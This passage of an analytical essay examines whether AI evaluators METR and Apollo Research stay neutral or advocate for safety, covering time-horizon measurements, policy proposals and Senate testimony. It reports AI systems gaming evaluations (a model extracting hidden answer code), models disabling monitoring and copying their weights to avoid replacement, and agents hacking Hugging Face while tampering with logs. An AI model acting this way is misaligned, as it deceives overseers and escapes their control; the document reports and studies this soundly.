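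The fitted curve also gives horizons for other success rates. If a model has a 50% horizon of *h* hours, its 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), where β describes how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer (METR, 2026). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of only three hours, so a reader who thinks it can reliably do 12-hour jobs is badly wrong.

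Forecasters like METR's chart because they can extend the line. The newsletter writer Benjamin Todd projected it forward to AGI by 2028 and called it perhaps the most important single piece of evidence that AGI would arrive soon. The AI Futures Project called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The Indian Express reports that people worried about AI safety use the chart as evidence of approaching disaster, while optimists use it to argue that AGI is close.

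The newsletter writer Zvi used METR's later estimate for Anthropic even more directly to argue about policy. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published in November 2026, Zvi took the estimate as a sign that time was running out and added, "We could stop the labs." RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. METR had measured an acceleration, but whether to stop the companies also depends on how dangerous the acceleration is and on the downsides of a halt.

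### How METR hedges the chart

When METR first announced the chart in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it cautioned that it was unclear how the trend corresponded to real-world impact. Many people still took the trend to cover every kind of task. In its notes on communication, METR wrote that it wished it had made clearer, in places such as this announcement, that its claims covered only software tasks that a computer can score.

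METR has since added more warnings. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it updates the chart, explains why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs. Since May 2026, METR has also labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because it had too few tasks that long. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

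In June 2026, METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and said that it didn't consider any of them a robust measurement. The model had cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

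An evaluator could have led with the 270 hours to alarm people or the 11.3 hours to reassure them. METR still judged, based on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI, that the model was not significantly ahead of its best rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research. In this case, the press also reported the uncertainty. Transformer put it in the headline, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, probably because cheating is more newsworthy than a confidence interval.

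METR updated its measurements in November 2026, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) included a caveat in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). AI still seems to lag in work that requires judgement.

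### A critic's alternative headline

Some critics blame the chart's readers more than METR. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR's data included only 14 tasks. Its author thinks the AI safety community in particular changed its forecasts and research priorities far too much based on this data, but explicitly doesn't blame METR.

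In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin blames METR partly for its choice of headline result. METR had rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a tidy test. On the messier half of the tasks that take people at least a minute, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR had a strong case for making this its main result, since these tasks are closer to what software engineers do. He doubts that the benchmark would have had the same impact if METR had done so.

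METR's fullest answer to criticism of this kind is a January 2026 post in which Kwa, one of the chart's main authors, accepts much of the criticism (METR, 2026). Kwa thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence didn't support. He noted that the tasks were better defined than much real work and required less background knowledge. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks in which a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

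Kwa stood by the long-run rate of growth, which he considered more important than the exact figure for any model, and by the paper's extrapolation that AI would reach a horizon of one working month in 2030. So METR does some of the forecasting itself. He did not explain why the results on messier tasks shouldn't have been the headline, although he listed messiness among the ways the benchmark differs from real work.

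Outside reanalysis supports him on the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried different treatments of human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

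Neither check settles Witkin's complaint about realism, because both use METR's own tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts that extend the chart with data on how AI performs at real work inside OpenAI. He found the forecasts greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks AI could complete, and that the gap was growing. Like the critic of the 14 tasks, he didn't accuse METR of bad faith, and he credited it with understanding the problem and trying to improve its tests.

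METR's technical choices push its time horizons both up and down, so they look more like practical compromises than a deliberate attempt to make AI look more capable. METR ignores human attempts that fail, and ErnestScribbler found that including them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR also times people who are new to the project, who usually need longer than someone who knows it well, and this makes the AI's horizon look longer.

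### Apollo's norms and the scheming headlines

In November 2025, alongside its conflict of interest rules, Apollo Research published five norms for communicating its science:

- It will communicate its findings truthfully, directly and accurately to governments, companies and the public.
- It will put scientific rigour first and make policy proposals that it can justify and that derive from its work.
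- It will encourage collaboration and peer review, and invite different points of view.
- It will work closely with relevant government bodies and support efforts that take account of what current methods can and can't do.
- It will, other things being equal, act to prevent the erosion of the field, for example through falling standards of evaluation.

Two of Apollo's norms are written on the assumption that it will be active in policy, whereas METR's notes are about reporting results. Apollo's norms are also more general. METR had to choose between two accurate titles that would leave readers with different impressions, and it couldn't make that choice by following a rule to be accurate. Apollo keeps each new project at its highest level of secrecy by default and has to justify sharing it more widely, so the public may not see everything it has found.

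Apollo's best-known result, published in December 2024 as *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, came almost a year before these norms, but it shows where they help and where they don't. The researchers gave six leading models a goal and let them discover, for example, that their developers wanted something else or planned to replace them. Five of the six schemed in at least one test. Some tried to disable their monitoring, or to copy what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. In most of the tests, the researchers had told the models to pursue the goal very strongly.

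Many headlines left out that instruction and said that OpenAI's o1 had lied and tried to avoid being shut down. Apollo's researchers had tried to prevent such readings. Alongside the paper, they published a list of things they had not shown, including how often models would scheme in ordinary use.

Apollo followed its first norm reasonably well, since the title claims only that models are capable of scheming, which the tests support. However, the title doesn't mention that the researchers set the models' goal and usually pressed them to pursue it. METR put this kind of context into the title and subtitle of its main chart, where headline writers were more likely to see it. But METR was guarding against a misreading that its staff would have disliked, while exaggerated stories about scheming could have helped Apollo win support for its work. Apollo's clarifications are therefore somewhat better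 evidence of neutrality than METR's caveats about the developer trial, even if they did less to change the headlines.

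## Policy proposals and where they stop

An evaluator can let others decide how to respond to its findings, or it can tell governments and companies what to do. How far it goes in making such recommendations is some of the best evidence of whether it campaigns alongside safety advocates as well as sharing their concerns.

### A scale of five steps

Suppose that Larkfield, the hypothetical testing firm, finds that a new model can break into the software that controls a water utility. It could take any of five steps, each of which commits it further to a political outcome than the one before:

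1. **Reporting a result:** it publishes how often the model succeeded and how it ran the test.
2. **Advising how to test:** it tells a government agency that testers should give a model many attempts, because a single try understates what the model can do.
3. **Recommending disclosure or access rules:** it proposes that developers report such results or let outsiders check them.
4. **Supporting a named bill:** it urges legislators to pass a particular bill on AI and public utilities.
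5. **Calling for development to slow or stop:** it asks developers to train nothing more capable until utilities are secure.

Reporting results and advising on tests fit Pielke's role of science arbiter, at least when someone has asked for the advice. Backing a bill or calling for a halt is issue advocacy. Recommending disclosure rules is harder to classify because it concerns evidence but can also be an attempt to get a particular rule adopted.

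A high place on the scale doesn't mean a lot of influence. In 2026 Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with a few congressional offices. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, as saying that one aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment. Under a law like this, an evaluator could help stop a model just by reporting a result.

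### Responsible scaling policies

In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, published its boldest proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. In such a policy, a company states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current safeguards, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying its models or making them more capable. METR wanted each policy to name the warning signs and the tests that would detect them. It also wanted companies to say what they would do if a model passed a limit before the safeguards were ready, and to let outsiders check that they followed their policies.

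In one of METR's examples, a company might promise to test whether its models could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. If a model could, the company would need safeguards to keep users from getting this help and security to prevent theft of the model. It could not deploy the model, even internally, until it had the safeguards. If its security fell short, it would have to protect the model as well as it could and avoid developing others with the same ability. For the most extreme abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR thought a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause.

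In a responsible scaling policy, a company voluntarily commits to stop development under certain conditions. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop when dangerous abilities appeared and otherwise continue.

The bargain depends heavily on the tests. METR admitted that the science was very new and that it might not be possible to catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. Someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe gives up fairly little by accepting the bargain, since they expect the tests to find nothing. Someone who wants a moratorium takes a bigger risk, because the harm from a missed warning could be irreversible. The proposal also made evaluators more important, because each promise needed a test and few organizations were developing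 any.

Some of METR's more cautious readers worried that people would misunderstand its support for responsible scaling policies. In the original text, which survives as ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies*, METR called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes. A month later, it replaced this with the more modest claim that widespread adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk compared with business as usual. It added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. According to a footnote, readers had worried that people might take METR to mean that companies' promises could replace regulation, or that conditional pauses were as good as an immediate worldwide pause would be if it could be achieved reliably.

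Other people who feared catastrophe liked the proposal because it was an alternative to campaigning for a pause. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay from 2023, criticizes pause advocacy for lacking a coherent policy and presents good responsible scaling policies as a concrete and necessary first step. In its revision, METR conceded some points to the critics but did not endorse an immediate pause, and said that its staff held varying views on regulation and pauses.

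METR was fairly open about where the proposal came from, crediting Paul Christiano with much of the content and thanking Chris Painter, now METR's president, and Holden Karnofsky for help with framing and language. When Karnofsky helped word this proposal for how AI companies should restrain themselves, he had a large indirect stake in Anthropic through his marriage.

### What became of the promise to pause

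In 2023, METR thought more than one developer could realistically adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. By February 2025, it had listed safety policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It has also identified what these policies have in common, most recently in December 2025.

Anthropic was one of the first companies to adopt such a policy, but rewrote it in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI legislation, later objected in a list of complaints about Anthropic that it had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about the risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the list.

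In its 2023 proposal, METR anticipated that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. A company could write an exception into its policy that let it continue development in some scenarios if it believed that other developers were creating unacceptable risks. But it would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing those risks, including "advocating intensively for regulatory action". It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own development was no longer safe.

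METR's exception would have made continuing embarrassing, since few companies would want to tell a government that their product posed an immediate danger of catastrophe. According to Calvin, Anthropic instead withdrew the general promise, so it has no broken commitment to explain. METR had acknowledged that voluntary commitments have this weakness, although in this case the company changed its promise openly rather than breaking it secretly.

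No title in METR's dated list of posts is about the rewrite. METR may have commented elsewhere, but its confidentiality rules would not have prevented it from discussing a public policy. An organization campaigning for responsible scaling policies would probably have objected prominently when a leading company dropped the promise to pause. METR continued to review Anthropic's risk reports.

Outsiders can still measure Anthropic against its own policy. In November 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote, in a passage quoted by Zvi, that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of METR's report and the policy. Under METR's original design, a company that had passed a limit without sufficient protections would have to pause further improvements. Cotra didn't add that Anthropic should stop.

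### Advice to US agencies

US agencies often publish a draft or a list of questions and invite anyone to comment. METR responded to five such requests between 2023 and 2025:

- **June 2023:** the National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked how to hold the makers of AI systems accountable.
- **June 2024:** the National Institute of Standards and Technology had drafted a guide to the risks of generative AI.
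- **September 2024:** the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had drafted guidance on the misuse of powerful models.
- **October 2024:** the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, had proposed reporting requirements for the development of advanced models and computing clusters.
- **March 2025:** the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was preparing a national AI Action Plan.

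Much of METR's policy advice is about how to test. METR asked the US institute for more guidance on making safeguards robust and on capability elicitation, which means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. It sent the Bureau of Industry and Security suggestions about security and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It sent the White House office a list of priorities, which leaves more room for political judgement. METR wrote to agencies under both President Biden and President Trump, so its willingness to advise didn't depend on who was in power.

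Even technical advice can affect how strict a policy is. Suppose an agency requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. With simple prompts, a new model completes 35% of them. After a skilled team spends two weeks improving the model's tools, it completes 60%. Whether the rule applies depends on what the agency's guidance says about this kind of elicitation. METR has good scientific reasons for wanting strong elicitation, since an attacker would also try to get the most out of a model. But its advice predictably means that more models will count as dangerous.

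### From promises to information

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing models before their release was not an adequate way to manage risk. Anyone who accepts this argument about timing will probably also want companies to disclose more about their internal models, since outsiders can't test a model they don't know exists.

METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025) set out its views at the time on which information would make those risks visible. The "should" in the title makes this a recommendation, though a company could follow it without a law requiring it.

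METR has since asked more of AI companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by major developers' agents, such as escaping from a test environment or fabricating results.

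METR asked companies in 2023 to promise to stop under certain conditions, but since 2025 it has mostly asked them to disclose more. This change might reflect political caution, or it might be a practical response to companies adopting safety policies that outsiders couldn't check. It isn't clear from METR's documents which explanation is right. People who oppose a pause can support the newer requests more easily.

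### Apollo's policy positions

Apollo Research's *Our current policy positions* is undated but almost certainly comes from the second half of 2024 or a little earlier. Apollo posted it after its first-anniversary report of 29 May 2024, mentioned plans for the rest of the year, and called the UK AI Safety Institute by the name it had until early 2025. Apollo had spent the previous six months answering governments' requests for information and preparing recommendations. It had also met officials from the EU, the UK, Singapore and the US, and people from the UN's advisory body on AI.

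Apollo's first position is that evaluations alone can't assure the safety of an AI system and that governments need several layers of defence. Apollo was telling potential customers that they needed more than evaluations, though some of the rest could come from its own research on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. Its second position is that developers should evaluate systems at every risky stage, including before they use a model internally. METR made a similar case in January 2025.

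In its third position, Apollo proposed linking test results to a database of incidents that the tested systems later cause. Governments could then see which tests had predicted real harm, and stop using ineffective evaluations or even particular evaluators. An organization that cared only about selling tests would be unlikely to propose this. Apollo also wanted whistleblower channels.

In its fourth position, Apollo asked governments to support a third-party evaluation industry, with a code of conduct and eventually certification. It wanted mechanisms to "evaluate the evaluators". Certification could improve tests, but it could also protect established firms like Apollo from new competitors.

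The fifth position goes furthest. Apollo wanted countries to share information on AI capabilities so that they could spot threats early and act together. This could lead to "cross-border licensing regimes or international treaties", and to clearer international red lines, meaning limits that no developer may cross. Apollo gave these as examples of appropriate responses and did not draft a treaty or say where the lines should be. But a licensing system would let governments forbid some development, so by mentioning one approvingly, Apollo went well beyond advising on tests, even though it did not ask for a particular law.

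Apollo's main concern in 2024 was loss of control, particularly through deception. It argued that deception makes other risks worse, since a model can make a test useless by hiding its hacking skills. So governments that care mostly about cyberattacks also have a reason to care about scheming.

By the end of 2025, Apollo Research was presenting this concern in national security terms. Its *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) discusses the annual US defence policy bill, which the House of Representatives had passed and the Senate had yet to consider. Apollo wrote that seven of the bill's provisions "hit the bull's eye" on security hazards from AI, explained why it thought they had high potential, and linked them to its own work.

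Apollo's praise for seven provisions in a pending defence bill is the closest either evaluator's documents come to supporting a named bill. Congress passes a huge defence bill nearly every year, so praising parts of one is less partisan than taking sides on a disputed AI law. The praise probably had little effect on whether the bill passed, but Apollo published it while senators could still change the provisions.

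### The Senate testimonies

METR and Apollo both testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026. *Rogue AI* (2026), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's official page for the hearing, lists Painter and Marius Hobbhahn among the witnesses, along with law professor Paul Ohm and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined Apollo's board in January, also testified. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* describes the hearing as partly a search for policy options, so the senators had invited the evaluators to make recommendations.

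Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, presented himself as a science arbiter. After giving his name and title, he stressed that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems." Business Standard reports that he has also called METR "humanity's preparedness team", a much grander description that assumes humanity has something to prepare for.

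Painter mostly described the attack on Hugging Face. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, he said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 helped compromise Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the attack an offshoot of a "much more ambitious goal" the agents had pursued.

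The agents' goal is an interpretation of what they wrote and did, unlike their number, which is recorded. METR had examined the evidence for this interpretation more closely than almost anyone outside OpenAI, but OpenAI had redacted much of it. Senators had to take more on trust about the agents' goal than about the number of messages Painter gave them.

Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Painter asked that the government and companies tell the public more about what the most advanced AI can do, how well safeguards work, and when agents behave in unwanted ways. He warned that detailed human supervision is often impossible because agents work so fast and in such numbers, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Several senators supported more public reporting.

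In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) introduced Apollo by describing the danger it studies, scheming. He called scheming a new kind of "insider threat", a term security officials normally use for disloyal employees. He also argued that AI was becoming more capable faster than researchers were learning to align it, and drew on evidence from outside Apollo's tests. He noted that Claude could make a piece of training code run three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026.

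Liu reports that Hobbhahn also thought the leading companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. He called the recent incidents warning shots and added, "Next time, we may not be so lucky." Kokotajlo (2026) made a similar forecast in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, putting the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. But Kokotajlo introduced himself differently, as someone who had left OpenAI partly because he was losing confidence that it would behave responsibly.

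Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout development and stronger monitoring during training, testing and use. Apollo sells evaluations and a monitoring product, Watcher, which it advertises on the same web page as Hobbhahn's account of the hearing. His advice may well be right, and he presumably founded Apollo because he believes in it, but if senators followed it, demand for Apollo's services would also increase.

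He also wanted to preserve people's ability to inspect how models reason. Beyond disclosing information, companies might have to give up training methods that make a model more capable but its reasoning unreadable, and so accept slower progress in some cases. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that they couldn't fully understand. METR had also argued for readable reasoning in March 2025.

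Other people at the hearing went further on policy than either evaluator did in the accounts by Liu and Krishnan. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired it, wanted AI developers to be liable for damage their systems cause, as other manufacturers are. Ohm urged strict liability, which applies even without negligence, when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. The senators disagreed about slowing AI development. Joni Ernst said that China wouldn't pause if the US did, while Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents run free.

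### The documents on the scale

The table gives the highest step that each document reaches. Several also contain material from lower steps.

| Document | Highest step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR on responsible scaling policies, 2023 | 5, conditionally | Companies promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| METR's comments to agencies, 2023 to 2025 | 2 or 3 | Largely about testing and security, but one concerns a mandatory reporting rule |
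| METR on danger before deployment, January 2025 | 2 | Criticizes testing only before release |
| METR on what companies should share, June 2025 | 3 | Recommends disclosure |
| METR on incident investigations, July 2026 | 3 | Asks for access to models and training data |
| Painter's testimony, September 2026 | 3 | Asks the government and companies to publish more |
| Apollo's policy positions, 2024 | 3, and partly beyond | Mentions licensing, treaties and red lines, but no particular law |
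| Apollo on the defence bill, December 2025 | 4, in part | Praises seven provisions of a pending bill |
| Hobbhahn's testimony, September 2026 | 3, and partly beyond | Asks for evaluations and monitoring, and for reasoning that people can inspect |

Most of these documents stop at recommending disclosure or access. None calls for an immediate halt to AI development.

### Silence on state bills and pauses

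Safety advocates and AI companies have fought over several state bills. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027.

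No post title on METR's list or on Apollo Research's *Our blog* mentions any of these bills. Neither organization has made support for a state bill a visible part of its public work, but the lists are weak evidence that neither has ever taken a position. Apollo's list is not a complete record of its policy work, since it omits both its policy positions and its article on the defence bill. An organization can also sign a joint letter or talk to legislators without publishing a post, and METR can classify its policy work as confidential.

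Neither METR nor Apollo has published an obvious rule against endorsing legislation. Apollo's communication norms allow policy proposals that it can justify and that derive from its work, which could cover support for a bill. METR's notes on communication leave room for some advocacy. The closest METR came to a rule was a 2024 disclaimer about the pace of AI progress, which it has since dropped from its mission text. METR also has a legal reason for restraint, since US charities can do only a limited amount of lobbying. Apollo no longer has this limit because it is now a company.

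The AI companies have campaigned more openly on legislation than the evaluators who test them. Dario Amodei cited SB 53 when he defended Anthropic's record, according to thezvi. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI was lobbying Congress publicly and privately for a national safety framework. Anthropic had its own draft bill.

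In September 2026, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. OpenAI said it would support the bill around the time the governor's office announced that he had signed it. In July, six House members from both parties had proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Evaluators would have expert knowledge to contribute to such bills, but also an obvious interest in a law that requires companies to hire people like them.

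Calls to slow AI development also multiplied in 2026. Employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" frontier AI development, and Amodei wrote an essay on the subject. Semafor reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Neither evaluator's list of posts includes a title about pacing or pausing, though in September Apollo argued for embedded evaluators, one of the measures Amodei had proposed.

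METR's Cotra was due to speak at a private briefing for senators that Sanders had arranged for 16 September. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* names the other speakers as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark, two of the best-known people warning about AI. By speaking, Cotra would lend METR's expertise to an event whose host wanted a pause, but she would not be endorsing his bill, just as Painter did not endorse Hawley's views on liability by testifying to his subcommittee. METR's employees can also back proposals in their own names without the organization taking a position.

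### Whether a request for evidence takes sides

METR and Apollo could defend most of their proposals by saying that better evidence helps everyone. For example, someone can support making companies report incidents without knowing how often agents misbehave, and the reports could surprise either people who fear a catastrophe or people who dismiss the danger.

Fist, Khan and colleagues give this defence some support in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing AI outweigh its downsides, but they recommend giving the government and the public a better view of how far companies have automated AI research. One of their tests for a policy is that it should have small downsides, or clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear. A person can therefore want more disclosure without wanting AI development to slow down.

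But Fist and colleagues also say that their preferred way of pacing AI would be impossible without preparation now, and disclosure is part of that preparation. People who oppose pacing in any form might reasonably object to preparing for it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin includes mandatory incident reporting among measures that might attract large majorities from both parties, and he treats it as an early item on a longer agenda. His podcast belongs to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism. Painter may or may not have had such an agenda in mind when he asked for more public reporting.

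Incident reporting isn't a partisan measure just because the safety camp supports it. Airlines report near misses, and people don't suspect the investigators of opposing air travel. Senators who disagreed about slowing AI development could still agree that they needed to know more. If recommending anything the safety camp supports counted as advocacy for that camp, evaluators could recommend almost nothing.

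The choice of evidence is a bigger problem for the defence. Painter asked for more information on capabilities, safeguards and unwanted behaviour by agents. Someone whose main concern is bias or surveillance would want to know how often AI systems wrongly reject job applicants, or which police forces use them. Companies have limited staff for reporting, and whatever they have to count will get attention. A disclosure rule focused on rogue agents would make the safety camp's concerns easier to study and other harms no easier to study than before.

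Incident reports can also mislead if they omit how much work the agents did. METR's 44 documented incidents would amount to about one in every 227 jobs if the agents had done 10,000 jobs, but about one in 227,000 if they had done ten million. A rare incident can still be serious, as the one at Hugging Face was, but a reporting rule that covered only failures would leave the public unable to judge the rate. An evaluator that wanted to be fair to both sides would ask for the totals too, even though they might make the danger look smaller.

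Requests for evidence are therefore not always neutral, since they can be advocacy for a new rule. Painter's general appeal for openness is a mild example. A detailed demand that companies let outside researchers analyse their training data is a stronger one, because it would burden companies and create work for evaluators. Neither request commits METR to the view that AI development should slow down.

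It would help if evaluators said in advance which findings would make them less worried. METR did this in its 2023 proposal, under which a company could carry on as long as accurate tests found no dangerous abilities that its safeguards couldn't handle. The proposal included a possible pause, but people who thought the danger was exaggerated could also see from it what would prove them right. They couldn't learn this from a rule that only requires companies to disclose incidents.

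## Staff careers, community ties and personal writing

METR's official documents are mostly limited to measurements and requests for information, but some of its employees write much more bluntly about AI risk under their own names.

### How many of METR's staff came from AI safety

In early 2026, Holden Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, defended the company's rewritten scaling policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), posted on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers write. Commenters argued about whether evaluators had been a good use of the safety community's money and people. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, thought METR had taken few of the community's experienced researchers. She estimated that only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining.

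Another commenter disagreed. Looking down METR's staff list, they recognized about half the names as people who had been around the AI safety scene for four to eight years. They named 14, including Barnes, and described their careers. For example:

- Ajeya Cotra had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy since at least 2018.
- Daniel Filan, who interviewed Barnes in 2024 and has since joined METR, had belonged to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's research centre in Berkeley and had hosted a podcast on existential risk from AI since 2020.
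- Hjalmar Wijk had been a summer fellow in 2019 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.
- Kit Harris had spent seven years at Longview Philanthropy, where he led investigations of possible grants in AI.
- Nikola Jurkovic had worked with an AI safety student group at Harvard.

Barnes replied that she had meant people who did full-time technical safety work before METR hired them, not people who were "around this space", and apologized if this was misleading. She also edited her original comment, apparently to add the words about full-time roles, and called the earlier version an overstatement. Going through the 14 names, she said she had already been counting Lawrence Chan, who had worked at Redwood Research. She accepted herself and Filan, though she considered neither a central example,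 and was unsure about Thomas Kwa, a MIRI researcher in 2022. She added that the commenter had missed the clearest example, David Rein.

The number therefore depends on what counts as coming from AI safety.

| Definition | METR staff who meet it |
|---|---|
| A full-time technical safety job, clear cases only | 2 (Chan and Rein) |
| The same, including people Barnes accepted as less typical | 4 (adding Barnes and Filan) |
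| The same, including safety grantmaking and the case Barnes was unsure about | 6 (adding Cotra and Kwa) |
| Years of involvement in any role, including fellowships, student groups and philanthropy | 15 (the commenter's 14 and Rein) |

If 14 people were about half of METR's staff, METR had roughly 28 employees, and between 7% and just over half of them came from AI safety.

Barnes and the commenter were partly answering different questions. Barnes was asking whether METR had taken researchers from other safety projects, and she pointed out that it hired Jurkovic straight from university, so no other project lost an employee. But his student years do matter to someone asking whether METR's staff come from the safety community, and the wider count is better for that question.

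Barnes's first claim comes close to playing down a tie, since it made the connection look smaller than it was. But she corrected it soon after someone challenged her, and although she disputed the number, she never denied that METR belonged to the community. She wrote that she keeps track of this when hiring because she doesn't want to pull people away from other good work. She would have little reason to worry about leaving the safety camp short of staff if METR had no connection to it.

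### What a shared past shows about bias

For comparison, Barnes named from memory 30 people at Anthropic who had worked on technical AI safety for several years, though she expected to be wrong about roughly two of them. By the strict definition, Anthropic, whose risk reports METR reviews, employs far more safety veterans than METR does.

A reader who knows only that a METR reviewer comes from the safety community can't predict whether that background will make the review too harsh or too gentle. A reviewer who fears losing control of AI may be too ready to believe that Anthropic is being reckless. But the same reviewer may also know and respect the people who wrote Anthropic's report, and assume they have thought of everything.

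Rein told Filan (2026), in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that Kwa and Ben West had jointly led the project behind METR's time-horizon chart. Kwa had been at MIRI, and West's forum profile lists the Centre for Effective Altruism as a former employer, so critics could easily have predicted an alarmist result. But Kwa later wrote METR's fullest account of the chart's limitations, and outside reanalysis supported the growth rate he stood by. The two leaders' backgrounds may still have influenced the decision to measure how long AI can work alone, which particularly interests people who worry about losing control of it.

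Shared backgrounds probably do more harm by leading evaluators to overlook the same assumptions than by making them dishonest. Suppose six people at Larkfield, the hypothetical testing firm, review a draft report, and all six learned about AI risk from the same essays and the same summer fellowship. They may catch every arithmetic error and still miss an assumption that a bank examiner or a labour economist would question at once.

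Some ties are more specific than membership of a community. METR thanks Longview's pooled funds for their support, so Harris moved from a funder to an organization that it helps to fund. Such moves are common in small fields, and this one doesn't show favouritism, but it makes it harder for outsiders to see the funder and the evaluator as independent of each other.

Filan's move has a similar effect on the public record. His 2024 interview with Barnes is one of the most detailed accounts of METR's thinking, and he asked her some awkward questions. But he already described himself as worried about existential risk, and he later became her colleague. A journalist from outside the field might have pressed her harder on whether METR was looking for the right dangers.

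### The claim that it is all one network

Kevin Bass, who called for an investigation of the "Anthropic Network", based his argument mainly on money. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, gave a stronger version in the same comment thread, but he was criticizing the safety community's strategy, not its honesty.

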